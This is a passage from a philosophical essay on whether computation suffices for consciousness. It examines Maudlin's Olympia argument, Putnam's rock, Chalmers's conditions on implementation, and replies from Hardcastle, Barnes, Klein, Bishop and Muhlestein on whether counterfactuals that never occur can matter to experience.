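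In his argument by subtraction, Olympia repeats the same run many times while the chains slowly rust. Eventually they become so weak that they would snap if a float pulled on them. No float ever does, and nothing marks the moment when they become that weak. According to the theory, however, the toothache stops with the armature's next trip.

In both arguments, Maudlin asks how the rest of the system could know. Zuboff's scientists asked the same question about their hemispheres, but it was weak there because replacing wires with cartridges changed what made the neurons fire. It is much stronger in Maudlin's arguments because every event in the run has the same causes with or without the metal, so anyone who claims that the experience has gone cannot point to anything that happened differently.

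Maudlin uses a pinball machine, an example he credits to Kevin Kelly, to answer the objection that different counterfactuals must mean different physical activity. A ball released from the same place at the same speed always takes the same path. It still takes that path if someone removes a few pins it never comes near, and a physicist would explain its course in the same way. Removing the pins changes what the ball would have done after a different push, but not what it does. Maudlin adds that if people could count anything they liked as a difference in physical activity, even a dualist could accept supervenience by declaring that every change in the soul is also a change in physical activity.

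Maudlin also applies the argument to an ordinary brain. Suppose that a perfected electroencephalograph records every neuron during two periods and the firings match exactly. Researchers would conclude that the person had the same experience twice. But between the two periods, someone cut a synapse that played no part in either. The brain would now respond differently to certain inputs, so a computationalist apparently has to allow that the person may have been conscious only the first time. Maudlin sees no reason to take this possibility seriously. The example deserves more attention than it has received alongside Olympia, because it doesn't depend on a strange machine.

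Some people would still rather give up supervenience. In a mailing-list discussion in 1999, Christopher Maloney argued that computation depends on the entire physical structure, including parts that are inactive during a run, because those parts affect the counterfactuals and therefore the program. Marchal asked him how an inactive block could be needed for an experience during one particular run. A contributor to the same thread maintained that supervenience is probably true of human brains but clearly false of Olympia, because of the lengths to which the builder has to go.

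This is consistent, but a restriction to brains doesn't help with the severed synapse. Giving up supervenience also weakens an argument that computationalists often use. To persuade people that a silicon brain could think, they imagine replacing neurons with chips one at a time and ask how it could matter what carries the signals. Maudlin notes that this appeals to an even stronger kind of supervenience than his, since the chips differ physically from neurons. If computationalists accept that an untouched piece of metal can end a toothache, they can't easily dismiss worries about replacing axons with copper wire.

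### What Maudlin keeps

Maudlin rejects one of the three theses, sufficiency, which holds that running a particular program guarantees experience. Computation may still be necessary for experience, and his argument does not show that counterfactuals are irrelevant to the mind.

He reaches this position by asking how far one can abstract from the brain's materials. Chips could replace neurons, and tanks sending pulses of water to one another could replace chips, while preserving the pattern of causes. Olympia becomes a candidate for experience only if one goes further and accepts information in place of causal contact. A sound chain that hangs slack carries the information that its trough is as expected, because otherwise it would have pulled the block, whereas a rusted chain can hang just as slack without carrying that information. Two machines can therefore do exactly the same thing while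 processing different information, and he thinks experience cannot be sensitive to that difference.

Maudlin concludes that if a system needs a certain program to have a mind, the counterfactual relations in that program must be supported "directly by the nature of physical activity in the system". The parts that would respond to a different input should be the same parts that are producing the present state. This is largely true of Klara. In Olympia, the armature produces all the present activity, and separate copies of Klara would respond if the input were different. Maudlin likens these copies, each frozen at one moment of Klara's operation, to the frames of a film. The passing armature makes them look like Klara at work, much as a projector makes still pictures appear to move.

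This means that if a plain replay lacks experience, adding a standby device that would start computing if the replay were disturbed doesn't give it experience. The more familiar explanation, that a replay lacks experience because it could not have responded to any other input, would then be incomplete at best. But Maudlin does not say which active causes would be enough for experience. They might have to be electrochemical, or any process with the right causal pattern might do.

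### Hardcastle's multiplication machine

In her 1993 reply, *Conscious Computations*, Hardcastle denies that the three theses conflict. She thinks Maudlin has confused an algorithm with the actual computations a machine performs when following it.

Hardcastle's example is a machine that multiplies the water levels in its tanks. By chance, every pair of numbers it receives includes a zero, so the answer is always zero and the machine only ever knocks out stoppers. Judging only by what it did, one might say it was computing a constant function. To count as a multiplier, it needs further tanks and floats that would handle other pairs, and these never move. An argument just like Maudlin's would then show that there can be no computational theory of multiplication. Since multiplication is as good an example of computation as any, Hardcastle concludes that something is wrong with the argument.

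She argues that multiplying two particular numbers depends only on the machine's activity at the time, while running a multiplication program also depends on what the machine would do with numbers it never receives. She treats consciousness the same way. Having a particular experience is exhibiting the appropriate pair of input and output, which depends only on present activity. Being a conscious system, or running a consciousness program, also requires the ability to have other experiences given other inputs.

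It follows that the bare armature has experiences. Hardcastle accepts this and denies only that the armature is a conscious system. She illustrates the distinction with leaves in her backyard, which the wind might blow for a moment into a configuration that mimics her brain state on waking. The leaves would then instantiate her experience on waking, although nobody would call them conscious.

So she gives up the necessity thesis, despite her claim to reconcile all three. On her view, a device with no interesting computational structure can have a toothache as long as it does the right things on one occasion, and a replay of a conscious run would presumably have experiences too. This is a simple answer to the question in dispute, but it gives computation only a small role. The program explains why a system can have many different experiences, while any particular one could occur without it.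 Maudlin had warned that allowing an armature to become conscious by computing a constant function would make a mockery of the computational theory.

The comparison with multiplication is also less close than it looks. People care whether a machine would multiply other numbers correctly because they want to use it, and *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* observes that this kind of reliability makes computers generally useful. Whether a machine counts as a multiplier can therefore depend on its idle tanks, even if they made no difference to what happened. But a toothache is something that happens, so if the idle tanks determine whether one occurred, that difference has to be explained. Maudlin partly anticipated this point. He conceded that intelligence and understanding depend on dispositions more plausibly than a tickle does, but he still thought it odd that Olympia could solve a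 problem intelligently with the second blocks out of the way and stupidly with them in place.

The leaves also create a difficulty for Hardcastle because she identifies an experience with an input-output pair, and they have no input or output. They share only a configuration with the waking brain. If a matching configuration is enough for experience, her view moves towards the view that a still frame from the film of Alice's brain would also be enough. Otherwise, the leaves have no experience, and she cannot use them to support her verdict on the armature.

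In a footnote to her paper, she questions whether the armature is unresponsive, since it fills a trough that has no barrier and drains one that has a protruding rod. This seems to be a mistake, because the barriers and rods are fixtures the builder installed to make the run come out right. The data are the water levels, and the armature does the same thing at each trough whatever the level.

### Whether the water does anything

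A computationalist can also deny that Olympia is running the program. Barnes (1991), in *The Causal History of Computational Activity*, argues that a machine's input must be an active cause of its computing, and that Olympia fails this condition. Olympia's input is the water in the troughs. During the expected run, the water only keeps the floats at T0 and T1 from falling once the latches open. The armature would move along and spray its hose just the same if the troughs were dry and the floats were glued in place.

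Barnes's reply keeps all three theses and rejects the assumption that running a program consists only of having the right dispositions. If Barnes is right, the sufficiency condition never implied that Olympia had a toothache, and removing the copies of Klara cannot end a toothache.

Barnes and Maudlin both think that active causes matter and that Olympia lacks the right ones. Much of their disagreement is over the word "computation". Barnes thinks computation requires the right active causes, so a computational theory of consciousness remains possible. Maudlin takes computation to be what the machine table describes, and the table doesn't specify active causes, so he thinks the theory fails. But anyone who adopts Barnes's stricter sense has to explain what kind of causation is enough, and a slightly different Olympia makes that difficult.

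Each trough could have a pressure plate, and the armature's track could have a catch. At T0 and T1, the weight of the water would open the catch and let the armature continue. At T2 and T3, a spring would lift the plate if the trough were empty, which would open the catch. The armature would then get from one end to the other only because of what each trough holds. With more levers, each plate could also set the barrier at the next trough, so that what the armature reads at one stop helps to cause what it writes at the next. The input would then be an active cause, but the copies of Klara would still be idle, and the second blocks could hang among their gears as before.

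Barnes could answer that releasing a catch is not enough and that the water must select what happens next from several possibilities, as it does in Klara. But in the modified Olympia, the other possibilities all depend on the frozen copies, so this answer makes idle machinery essential again. He could instead require an internal causal pattern much closer to Klara's. That would exclude the new machine, but it would also abandon the idea that the machine table determines which level matters.

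The modified armature also poses a problem for Maudlin. Even without the copies, each step helps cause the next, as in a row of falling dominoes, although the armature can complete only one sequence. If a plain replay lacked only active causation to be conscious, the armature would be conscious. Maudlin can avoid this result because he suggests that computation may also be necessary.

Disqualifying Olympia also leaves the problem of the severed synapse unsolved. In an ordinary brain, signals from the senses actively cause what happens next, both before and after someone cuts a connection that the brain isn't using. The brain meets Barnes's condition in both cases, so the computationalist still has to say whether the cut affects consciousness.

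*The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007) replies to Maudlin by proposing that a damaged system can run a smaller program. If a computer would malfunction given a wrong input, it no longer implements the original computation, but it may implement another that is still sufficient for consciousness. The brain with the severed synapse could thus remain conscious by running a program that agrees with the old one wherever the missing connection isn't involved. On this view, a machine that merely displays the right activity, without checking at every step whether it has malfunctioned, implements nothing of interest and has no experience.

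The proposal gives up supervenience on activity alone, on the grounds that activity doesn't reveal what a system is computing. If someone wires up the switches of a cellular automaton in a chaotic heap, with many extra wires carrying unrelated signals, an observer who watches only the switches will learn little about the automaton, because there is no grid to see. The observer could find the grid by following the signals in the wires, but according to *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics*, that works because it traces causation. This is a good argument against looking at the switches alone, but Maudlin can accept it, since the signals in the wires are activity too.

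The rusting chain is a problem for the requirement to check at every step. In a version of Olympia without the copies, a float that moved would pull a brake and stop the armature. No float moves on a normal run, so the brake cable could rust through without any effect. It is hard to see why an intact cable should make the difference between a toothache and no experience. The pressure plates avoid this problem because their check is part of what drives the machine. If the link between a plate and its catch rusts through, the armature stops. Such a check is active causation, and it adds a physical difference that counts even under Maudlin's version of supervenience.

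### Klein's dispositions and oracles

Colin Klein first replied to Olympia in 2008 and returned to it in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"* (2018), a chapter in a handbook on the computational mind. In the 2008 reply, he noted that consciousness seems to depend on what a system does, while computation seems to depend on how it is built, including parts that do nothing. To remove this mismatch, he proposed a dispositional theory of implementation, in which the activity of computing depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does the computing. The theory doesn't require extra structure, so a system can implement a program running on some inputs without being able to run it on all of them.

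A disposition can remain even when the corresponding simple counterfactual is false. A fragile glass packed in straw is still fragile, even though it would not break if it fell. Similarly, the thin pieces of metal in the argument by addition change what the copies of Klara would do, but leave every gear as it was. On a theory in which consciousness depends only on the intrinsic properties of the parts that are computing, metal that never touches those parts is irrelevant.

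This reply also solves the problem of the severed synapse. The brain still implements its program for inputs that do not require the lost connection, and the researchers can trust their matching records. No other computational reply handles this case as naturally while keeping supervenience. But it gives up the requirement that a machine be ready for every possible tape before it can run a program on one.

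Olympia's idle copies cannot matter, so the armature must implement the program either both with and without them or in neither case. If it implements the program on this one tape, a replay can do so too, and the necessity condition either fails or means very little. It seems more natural to say that the armature does not implement the program. It is disposed to travel along the row, knock whatever sticks out and spray water, but not to respond to what is in a trough. It therefore implements nothing like Klara's program, and neither does Olympia while only the armature moves. In their 2026 answer to Olympia, Kanai and Ma similarly refuse to count idle devices as part of its present causal structure.

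One can challenge the dispositional theory by considering the parts that do move. A gear in Klara may turn only one way during a run, though it could turn the other way under conditions that never occur. If the present experience requires that unused capacity, it still depends on something that doesn't happen. This is less strange than depending on a piece of clockwork in the next room, because the capacity belongs to a gear at work. Whether this dependence is acceptable is a general question about unused alternatives that arises for any machine or brain.

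In *Olympia and Other O-Machines* (2015), Klein classes machines that merely reproduce a pre-programmed series of changes as O-machines. Turing described O-machines in the late 1930s. They work like his ordinary machines but can also consult an "oracle", a component that answers a question in one step, with no specification of how. Klein's classification applies even though a machine that replays its changes would behave like a Turing machine in different circumstances.

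He reaches this conclusion by considering interventions, which are changes to one part of a system made to find out what depends on it. A machine's basic operations are the primitive places at which one can intervene. In Klara, one could interfere with the reading of a trough or with the clockwork's passage from one internal state to the next. While Olympia's armature is moving, nothing works out the next internal state, so there is no such process to interfere with. The barrier at T2 already settles what the machine does there, much as if an oracle had supplied the answer.

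On this account Olympia still computes, but it is the wrong kind of machine to threaten arguments about Turing machines. Maudlin's sufficiency condition applies to any machine with the right program, so it must be replaced by a narrower one that also specifies how the machine runs the program. Maudlin could fairly reply that this concedes his point, since the program alone is then no longer enough. Computationalists also have reason to be uneasy, because the theory's appeal was that a mind could run on very different machinery, and now it matters whether a machine works out its next step or uses one prepared in advance.

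A further complication is that interventions are also about what would happen. Someone who fills T2 will start a copy of Klara if the chain is sound and nothing if it has rusted, so what one can learn by intervening still depends on an idle chain. This is harmless in Olympia's case as long as one denies that it has any experience with either chain. But the same test can give different results for two periods of identical activity in the brain with the severed synapse. *Olympia and Other O-Machines* therefore works best when combined with the earlier theory of dispositions, which accounts for that case.

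Klein's 2018 chapter, *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"*, separates Olympia from a family of objections easily confused with it. These claim that any sufficiently complex object implements any finite-state automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and no unlimited tape. If that were so, a rock warming in the sun would run every such program at once, and a theory that made running the right program sufficient for consciousness would imply that rocks everywhere are conscious. Klein points out that Maudlin doesn't need this claim. Maudlin assumes that suitable requirements about counterfactuals exclude the rock, and the difficulty he raises comes from those requirements, so a computationalist who relies on them to exclude the rock still has to answer Olympia.

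Klein also reads Maudlin's target narrowly, as the claim that some Turing machine can be conscious. This leaves some room, though perhaps not much, for someone who ties consciousness to a different kind of computation. Maudlin says similar conditions are easy to state for finite-state machines, and he chose the Turing machine because he considered it the most general case. To escape his argument, the other kind of computation would have to include requirements about active causes that a machine table leaves out.

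The chapter also mentions a puzzle about inertness. Xenon hardly reacts chemically with anything, yet people who inhale enough of it lose consciousness, and scientists do not fully understand how inhaled anaesthetics work. But xenon enters the brain and changes what neurons do, so it is not a natural counterpart of the untouched block. A counterpart would be a gas that abolished consciousness while leaving every neuron firing exactly as before.

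## Whether unused alternatives can matter, 1988 to 2025

The claim that any complex object runs any program, which Klein treated separately from Olympia, is the main reason defenders of computation demand counterfactual sensitivity. Hilary Putnam gave the best-known argument for this claim in 1988, in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality*. He claimed to prove that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton, and concluded that computational functionalism could not be the foundation of a theory of mind. Anyone who wants to keep computational functionalism has to find a mistake in the proof or accept that rocks have minds.

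### Four minutes of a rock

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out Putnam's proof before answering it. Putnam argues that a rock is never in the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings act on it like a natural clock. Anyone can therefore divide a stretch of time into intervals and treat everything the rock goes through in one interval as a single state. Putnam's example uses seven one-minute intervals and an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. He counts the rock as being in A during the odd-numbered intervals and in B during the even-numbered ones, so it goes through the automaton's sequence, ABABABA.

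The same method works for the ring of five cells. A rock lies in the sun from nine o'clock, and someone writes down which pattern of the ring each minute stands for.

| Minute beginning | State of the rock | Pattern it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | r1 | 00100 |
| 9:01 | r2 | 01010 |
| 9:02 | r3 | 10001 |
| 9:03 | r4 | 11011 |

In the fifth minute the ring would return to 01010, so the rock's fifth state, r5, gets that label too. The physical state that stands for 01010 is then "r2 or r5". With enough labels of this kind, the rock's states can be matched to the ring's for any length of time.

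Some critics reply that "r2 or r5" isn't a natural state of a rock. Chalmers doesn't rely on this reply, because whether something has a mind should be an objective matter, and he doubts that any objective line between natural and unnatural states could rule such states out. Others object that Putnam's states change with time, but Putnam uses the times only to pick the states out.

Nobody can fill in the table's last column without first working out what the ring does, which is suspicious. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, a forum post, points out that a list of consecutive integers would serve just as well as a rock. Integer 1 would stand for the first step of a computation, integer 2 for the second, and so on, which only lists the steps. With a real circuit, an engineer can write "high voltage means 1" before anyone knows what the ring will do. This is a good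 reason to think that, in the rock's case, all the computing happens in the labeling. But it concerns how people arrive at the labels, and a computationalist still has to say what the rock lacks.

Like the rock, a replay of the ring goes through four states that match the run, and those states would have followed one another in the same way whatever the ring's rule had been. The replay looks more like the ring than the rock does, since its cells hold the actual digits and nobody needs a table to read them. If that resemblance doesn't count, then either the rock and the replay both compute, because going through matching states is enough, or neither does, because their transitions lack something that computing requires.

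### A clock and a dial

Chalmers thinks Putnam has matched only a trace, the states an automaton happens to go through on one run. To implement the automaton, a system must satisfy what Chalmers calls strong conditionals, meaning that if it were in the physical state that stands for one state of the automaton, however it got there, it would go into the physical state that stands for the next.

The rock fails this test in two ways. First, even the transitions it made were unreliable, since a cloud at 9:01 could have sent it into a state that isn't in the table. Putnam argues that a being with unlimited mathematical ability could deduce the rock's later states from its state at one time, given the influences that reached it afterwards. Chalmers replies that the deduction can't use those later influences, because the first state is supposed to lead to the second. If one may specify everything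 that acts on the rock in the second minute, one might as well specify its state then. Second, the table omits the 28 patterns that the ring never entered. It has no entry for 11010, for example, so nothing about the rock reflects the fact that the ring would have gone from there to 11000.

Putnam distrusted counterfactuals because a standard analysis of them relies on a vague notion, the similarity of other possible worlds to the actual one. Like laws of nature, Chalmers's conditionals describe transitions that happen in all circumstances, or nearly all, so they don't depend on similarity.

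He then shows how easily a system can meet this stricter test. The system needs a clock and a dial. A clock is any part that reliably goes through a sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a dial is any part that stays where someone sets it, such as marks on a rock. He thinks most physical systems probably contain both.

For the ring, we can let the first clock reading with the dial at position one stand for 00100, and the following readings for 01010, 10001, 11011 and so on. With the dial at position two, the first three readings stand for 11010, 11000 and 11101. A dial with sixteen positions covers all 32 patterns. The rule only produces patterns with an even number of 1s, because each cell counts towards exactly two others. The sixteen patterns with an odd number of 1s therefore never follow another pattern, so each has to start a sequence at its own dial position. Every even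 pattern comes second in one of these sixteen sequences.

From any reading, this device moves to a reading that stands for the correct successor. Chalmers supposes that the clock has infinitely many states, so that it never runs out. The device satisfies all 32 of the ring's conditionals, yet it is only a player with sixteen recordings and a dial to select among them. Requiring the right move from every state therefore isn't enough to separate computing from replaying if one is free to choose what counts as a state. Here the state is the reading of the clock and dial, so flipping a digit on the player's screen doesn't change the state.

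Chalmers accepts this result and concludes that an automaton without input is too simple to describe a mind. Its states form a single path, or a few separate paths, that never branch. A person, by contrast, would have gone through different states if their surroundings had been different. Chalmers says that a wind-up toy, or perhaps a videotape of his life, could go through the same states as he does but would have no cognition, because it could never do anything else.

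An objection to this is that people who are blind, deaf and paralysed receive no input but plainly have minds. Chalmers replies that their brains would still respond if something stimulated the optic nerve or the visual cortex, so we only need to draw the boundary of the system further in.

But adding input doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose one machine outputs zero for every number it receives, while another tests whether the number is prime and then outputs zero either way. Now give the first machine a dial and a memory that records every input. Each possible history of inputs puts it into a different state, so someone can label these states to match the prime tester's, and all the conditionals are true. Chalmers calls this result counterintuitive. It implies that two people who behaved alike in all circumstances would have the same mental states, as long as each carried a video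 camera and a dial. Functionalism about automata of this kind would then come close to behaviourism, the view that the right behaviour is enough for a mind.

His remedy is to divide the state into parts. In what he calls a combinatorial state automaton, a state is a list of values, each belonging to a separate region of the system, and the rule specifies how each value depends on the others. This is the condition behind the first section's requirement that the ring have five physical parts. The clock and dial fail it because no part of them stands for the ring's first cell. Changing only that cell would require moving the whole device to a different reading.

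A critic can still choose labels that fit any rule if each part of the system keeps a record of all the parts. Chalmers works through a system with three parts, in which every part stores at each step what all three held at the step before. The system triples in size at every step, so after a hundred steps it is about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> times larger. A fake brain of this kind would fill the universe while simulating a fraction of a second of a real brain's activity. Chalmers admits that such a system, if it could exist, would wrongly count as implementing the automaton. He suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, but leaves the details open.

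Gamez, in *Computation Theories of Consciousness*, finds no theory of implementation convincing and says that combinatorial state automata "don't work". In his view, computing is something people do with objects. Someone who wants to know when the planets will align can watch the solar system until they do. The solar system then serves as a computer, though its behaviour has not changed. Gamez may be right about the ordinary meaning of "computer", but Chalmers's conditions do not mention users. Whether five parts affect one another as the ring's rule requires does not depend on how anyone uses them.

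Chalmers's final account excludes the plain replay because none of its five separate cells affects another. It excludes the player with sixteen recordings because the player has no separate cells, even though it goes to the right place from every reading. Only a system that has separate cells and goes to the right place from every reading implements the ring. Most of what the account requires of such a system concerns moves it never makes.

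### Bishop's clockwork robot

Mark Bishop, then a cybernetics researcher at the University of Reading, objected that those unused moves can be left out once the input is known. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) starts with a machine that Turing described, a wheel that clicks through a third of a turn every second unless a brake holds it. If the brake's setting is not specified, each position of the wheel has two possible successors. If the brake is off throughout, the wheel cycles through positions one, two and three, and if it is on throughout, the wheel stays still. Neither sequence branches, so a rock or a car's milometer can match it by Putnam's method.

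Bishop applies this to a robot, R1, whose program supposedly gives it experiences and meets all of Chalmers's conditions. R1 looks at a stationary red square and repeatedly reports its colour. A second robot, R2, goes through states that match R1's by Putnam's method, but it couldn't have gone through any others. According to Chalmers, only R1 sees red.

Now an engineer turns R1 into a copy of R2 step by step. At each point where the program could branch, the engineer deletes a branch it doesn't take. The square stays red, so the robot keeps going through the same states and giving the same report. Bishop asks what it is like to be the robots in between. If R1 has a vivid experience of red and R2 has none, the experience must fade or vanish somewhere along the way. But each robot differs from the one before only in lacking a sequence of states that neither enters. Bishop finds it implausible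 that this could change the experience, and concludes that R1 and R2 have the same one. Since any object can do what R2 does, either everything has experiences or functionalism is false. Bishop (2009) extends this choice to cognition in *A Cognitive Computation Fallacy?*, arguing that either computation is neither necessary nor sufficient for cognition or everything in the universe is to some degree conscious.

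He modelled the argument on one of Chalmers's. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers argues that any system with the same functional organisation as a conscious one, and in the corresponding state, has the same kind of experience. He imagines chips gradually replacing someone's neurons. If the person's experience faded, they would still believe that they saw bright red when they saw only something dim, and it is hard to believe that a rational person could be so wrong about their own mind.

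In discussion, Chalmers had told Bishop that R2 differs from R1 because R2 isn't sensitive to its input. Bishop replies with a case in which R1 is damaged. If the link between R1's camera and the memory that holds its picture breaks, leaving the memory stuck on a red square, R1 will report red whatever is in front of it. Its program still reads the same numbers, so its experience should stay the same, much as a person might hallucinate red. Bishop infers that insensitivity to input can't be what deprives R2 of experience.

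Chalmers replied on a web page of responses to his critics, which he maintained until about 2005. He says that a robot with a stuck camera is like a blind person. It has lost its connection to the world, but its internal processes could still go differently, whereas R2's could not. He finds it most plausible that an ordinary person and a blind person are conscious, but that a humanoid programmed to go through a single series of brain states is not. He also denies that the fading argument carries over to Bishop's case. When chips replace neurons, the person's beliefs survive, which is why fading experience would be so strange. Bishop's deletions plausibly destroy the robot's beliefs along the way, so there need not be any stage at which a rational believer is badly wrong about its own experience.

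Chalmers is right about the camera. Breaking it removes sensitivity at the edge of the system but leaves every branch of the program in place, so it isn't a small version of what the engineer does. His point about beliefs is also fair, since believing something is largely a matter of what one would say and do in various circumstances. That point answers the comparison with fading qualia, but Bishop doesn't need the comparison. He can still ask how a robot's experience of red could depend on code that its processor never reads.

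Chalmers says it is hard to see how any physical property could affect consciousness. He thinks the laws linking the two could have been different, so he sees no special difficulty in laws that make consciousness depend on what a system would do. This shows that the view is possible, but the same reasoning would permit laws that make consciousness depend on a clockwork in the next room, and few people would accept those without some positive reason.

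The unused alternatives can't all matter. Gamez points out that a general-purpose computer's ability to run other programs doesn't affect the computation it is carrying out. If the robot's disk also holds a word processor, deleting it shouldn't make the robot's experience of red fade. Chalmers's view therefore requires that the running program's unused branches matter and that other unused programs don't, although the processor executes neither. He could say that the branches are part of the mind's organisation and the word processor isn't. He might also say that some branches matter more than others. Perhaps seeing something as red consists partly in being able to tell it from green, so that deleting the branches for other colours would alter the experience but deleting those for chess would not. This would answer Bishop's question about the stages, but it wouldn't explain how an ability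 that the robot isn't using affects what it sees now.

Bishop's case has its own weakness, because his deletions change more than the alternatives. He removes a branch by replacing a transition that depends on the input with one that doesn't. At a branching point in a real computer, the processor fetches a number, compares it with another and jumps to different code depending on the result. An engineer could delete the code that would have run if the square had been green, and the robot's activity would stay exactly the same. But the robot would still check the square at every branching point, and it would fail if the colour changed. To turn it into clockwork, the engineer would also have to delete the comparisons, and the processor would then do less than before.

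Someone who thinks experience depends only on activity can therefore say that deleting the unused code changes nothing, while deleting the comparisons may well make the experience fade. Bishop's question is then no objection to this view at the steps that turn R1 into a replay, but it remains an objection to Chalmers, whose conditions fail as soon as any unused code is deleted.

Chrisley (2006), in the talk *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness*, recast Bishop's argument as a dilemma and set out to rebut it. On a weak notion of computation, whether something computes depends too much on the observer for computation to explain anything. On a strong, causal notion, the explanation has to include states that never occur. As Chrisley presents it, Bishop concludes that such an explanation can't be physicalist, since two systems could have different experiences while differing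 only in counterfactual properties, which are not physical. But deleting code from the robot's memory is a physical change. The robot's unused alternatives exist because its memory holds a certain pattern of charges, and the engineer alters that pattern. A computationalist who says that the deletion matters gives up the idea that experience depends on present activity alone, which is a serious concession, but one that physicalists can make.

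### Light from two sources

Bishop's series removes parts of the program, whereas Muhlestein (2013), in *Counterfactuals, Computation, and Consciousness*, describes a case in which every part stays in place and keeps working. He reasons that if consciousness comes from purely computational processes in the brain, emulating those processes should produce it, because an emulation of a computation is an equivalent computation. He imagines a cellular automaton that emulates an entire human brain. It follows the rule of the Game of Life, in which a cell is on at the next step if exactly three of its neighbours are on, stays as it is if exactly two are, and is otherwise off. The cells signal to one another with light, and a clock signal sets when they sample the light that reaches them.

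A projector shines a recording onto the automaton as it runs. In Marchal's case, which inspired this one, the film took over from broken gates, but here the cells still detect light and apply the rule. Muhlestein adjusts the brightness so that the total light stays the same. If one unit is the least light a neighbour can detect, a lit cell normally gives out four units. When the projector is on, the cell gives out two and the projector supplies the other two. Either source alone would be bright enough for the neighbours to detect.

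If a cell fails to light up when it should while the projector is on, the projector's two units still reach its neighbours. They behave as though nothing were wrong, just as they would in a replay. Yet as long as nothing fails, every cell receives the same light and takes the same step as it would with the projector off. Muhlestein infers that one can blur the distinction between a computation and a recording as much as one likes without changing the physical implementation of the computation. He therefore finds a purely computational account of consciousness unsatisfactory, because it has to treat the two differently.

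He anticipates the objection that the signal really comes from one source or the other. The clock delays the cells' sampling until the light from both sources has fully mixed, and photons of the same wavelength are identical, so it is impossible to say which of them carried the signal.

The masking may be incomplete. If dark cells give out no light, the projector can supply light that a cell fails to give, but it can't remove the light of a cell that comes on when it should be off. The neighbours would detect that cell's two units and respond. The automaton would then have lost its sensitivity to cells that fail to light, but not to cells that light when they shouldn't.

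If the shares vary while the total stays at four units, the change from computing to replaying happens in definite stages, which begin where one source or the other crosses the threshold. When a cell gives 3.5 units and the projector 0.5, the projector can't trigger a neighbour unaided, so the neighbour's response still depends on the cell. When each gives two units, either is enough. When the cell gives 0.5 and the projector 3.5, the neighbour responds whatever the cell does, and the cell's own light is too weak to trigger it. A detector that receives four units throughout behaves the same at every stage, even though the cells give out less and less light.

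How much of a problem this is depends on what a computationalist thinks a replay lacks. With two units from each source, a neighbour's response no longer depends on whether the cell is lit. A theory that requires such dependence therefore implies that the computation has been disrupted, even though every cell is working normally. A theory that requires active causation implies that the automaton keeps computing until its own light is too faint to contribute. When two people push a car that either could have moved alone, both are pushing it. Likewise, the cell's light helps trigger the neighbour, and the recording is a redundant second cause.

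### Rocks or idle parts

In a 2012 article subtitled *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, Gary Bartlett described a dilemma for computationalists. If computing doesn't require counterfactual sensitivity, then Putnam's mapping succeeds, and everything performs the computations that are supposed to produce experiences of pain and colour. If computing does require it, then whether there is an experience can depend on structure that does nothing at the time, such as Olympia's idle copies of Klara or the unread code in Bishop's robot.

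Hardly any computationalist will accept that everything computes, because a theory on which every rock has every experience explains nothing about brains. Chalmers openly accepts instead that unused alternatives matter. A theory could also take a middle position, requiring the parts of a system to affect one another during the run in the pattern the program specifies, but not requiring the system to be able to handle situations that never arise. Requiring active causation alone would not exclude the rock, because its temperature at one moment helps cause its temperature at the next. Requiring the pattern as well would exclude it, because the rock has no five parts that act on one another as the ring's cells do.

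*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, the 2025 classification of objections, lists this difficulty as one of fourteen. It places the difficulty at the level of physical implementation and assigns it the first of three degrees of force, which means that it counts against computational functionalism but doesn't rule out digital machines being conscious for some other reason. The paper grants that a requirement about counterfactuals might exclude rocks and videotapes, but maintains that "a version of the problem prevails".

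Its main illustration is an electronic gate that outputs five volts when both inputs are at five volts, and zero volts otherwise. If five volts stands for 1, the gate computes "and". If five volts stands for 0, the same gate computes "or". The classification uses this example to argue that things can differ in what they compute without differing in what they do. But the example shows that we choose which voltage stands for 1. It doesn't involve unused alternatives, since the gate would respond to every pair of voltages in the same way under both readings. For Chalmers, the gate implements both functions at once, and swapping the labels would not change an experience that depended on the gate's causal structure.

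The classification's second consideration, taken from Klein, is that anaesthetics presumably work by blocking mechanisms that would otherwise have been active, not by disabling ones that would have stayed inactive anyway. This is plausible, but it doesn't settle the question. A drug that stops neurons from firing changes both what the brain does and what it could do, so both sides expect it to abolish consciousness.

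The classification also notes, in the computationalist's favour, that inactive parts can carry information, as when an artificial neuron doesn't fire. In the ring, for example, a cell becomes 1 only if exactly one of its neighbours is 1, so the neighbour that holds 0 matters as much as the one that holds 1. This explains how a neuron that isn't firing can be part of the brain's present activity. It doesn't help with Olympia's copies of Klara or Bishop's deleted code, because nothing in the run depends on their being inactive. The classification is right that anyone who claims experience depends on such things must explain how, and Chalmers's remark about contingent laws doesn't explain this.

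So the problem remains, though its size depends on how one describes the system. Taken as a whole, the ring uses three of its 32 transitions on the way from 00100 to 11011. But each cell responds only to its two neighbours, which can hold four combinations of values. The five cells therefore have twenty possible responses, which determine all 32 transitions. The run uses fourteen of these responses. If the ring continues undisturbed, it uses two more at the next step and then repeats, so four never occur. Dividing the state into parts, as Chalmers did to exclude the rock, therefore also reduces the share of the computation that never happens.

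One of those four is the second cell's response when both of its neighbours are 1. An engineer could replace that cell with one that becomes 1 in this case instead of 0 without changing any pattern in the run. Under a theory that requires the whole transition function, the ring would then no longer implement its rule, and a similar replacement in a brain might end an experience. That is still hard to believe, although the missing response, like the unused capacity of a turning gear in Klara, at least belongs to a part that is active. A cell built to a different rule may well differ internally, even if it responds correctly to the inputs it actually receives.

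A computationalist can deny that a replay has experience without taking a side in this dispute. A replay's cells never respond to their neighbours, so it lacks the fourteen responses that occurred in the computed run as well as the six that didn't. The computationalist can point to the missing fourteen without claiming that the other six made any difference.

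## Lookup tables, shuffled frames and cached steps, 1981 to 2026

A plain replay derives none of its states and could not have responded correctly to a different input. A machine that runs on a lookup table has only the first of these failings. The table stores an answer or next state for every possible input, so the machine always responds correctly without working anything out.

### An answer for every conversation

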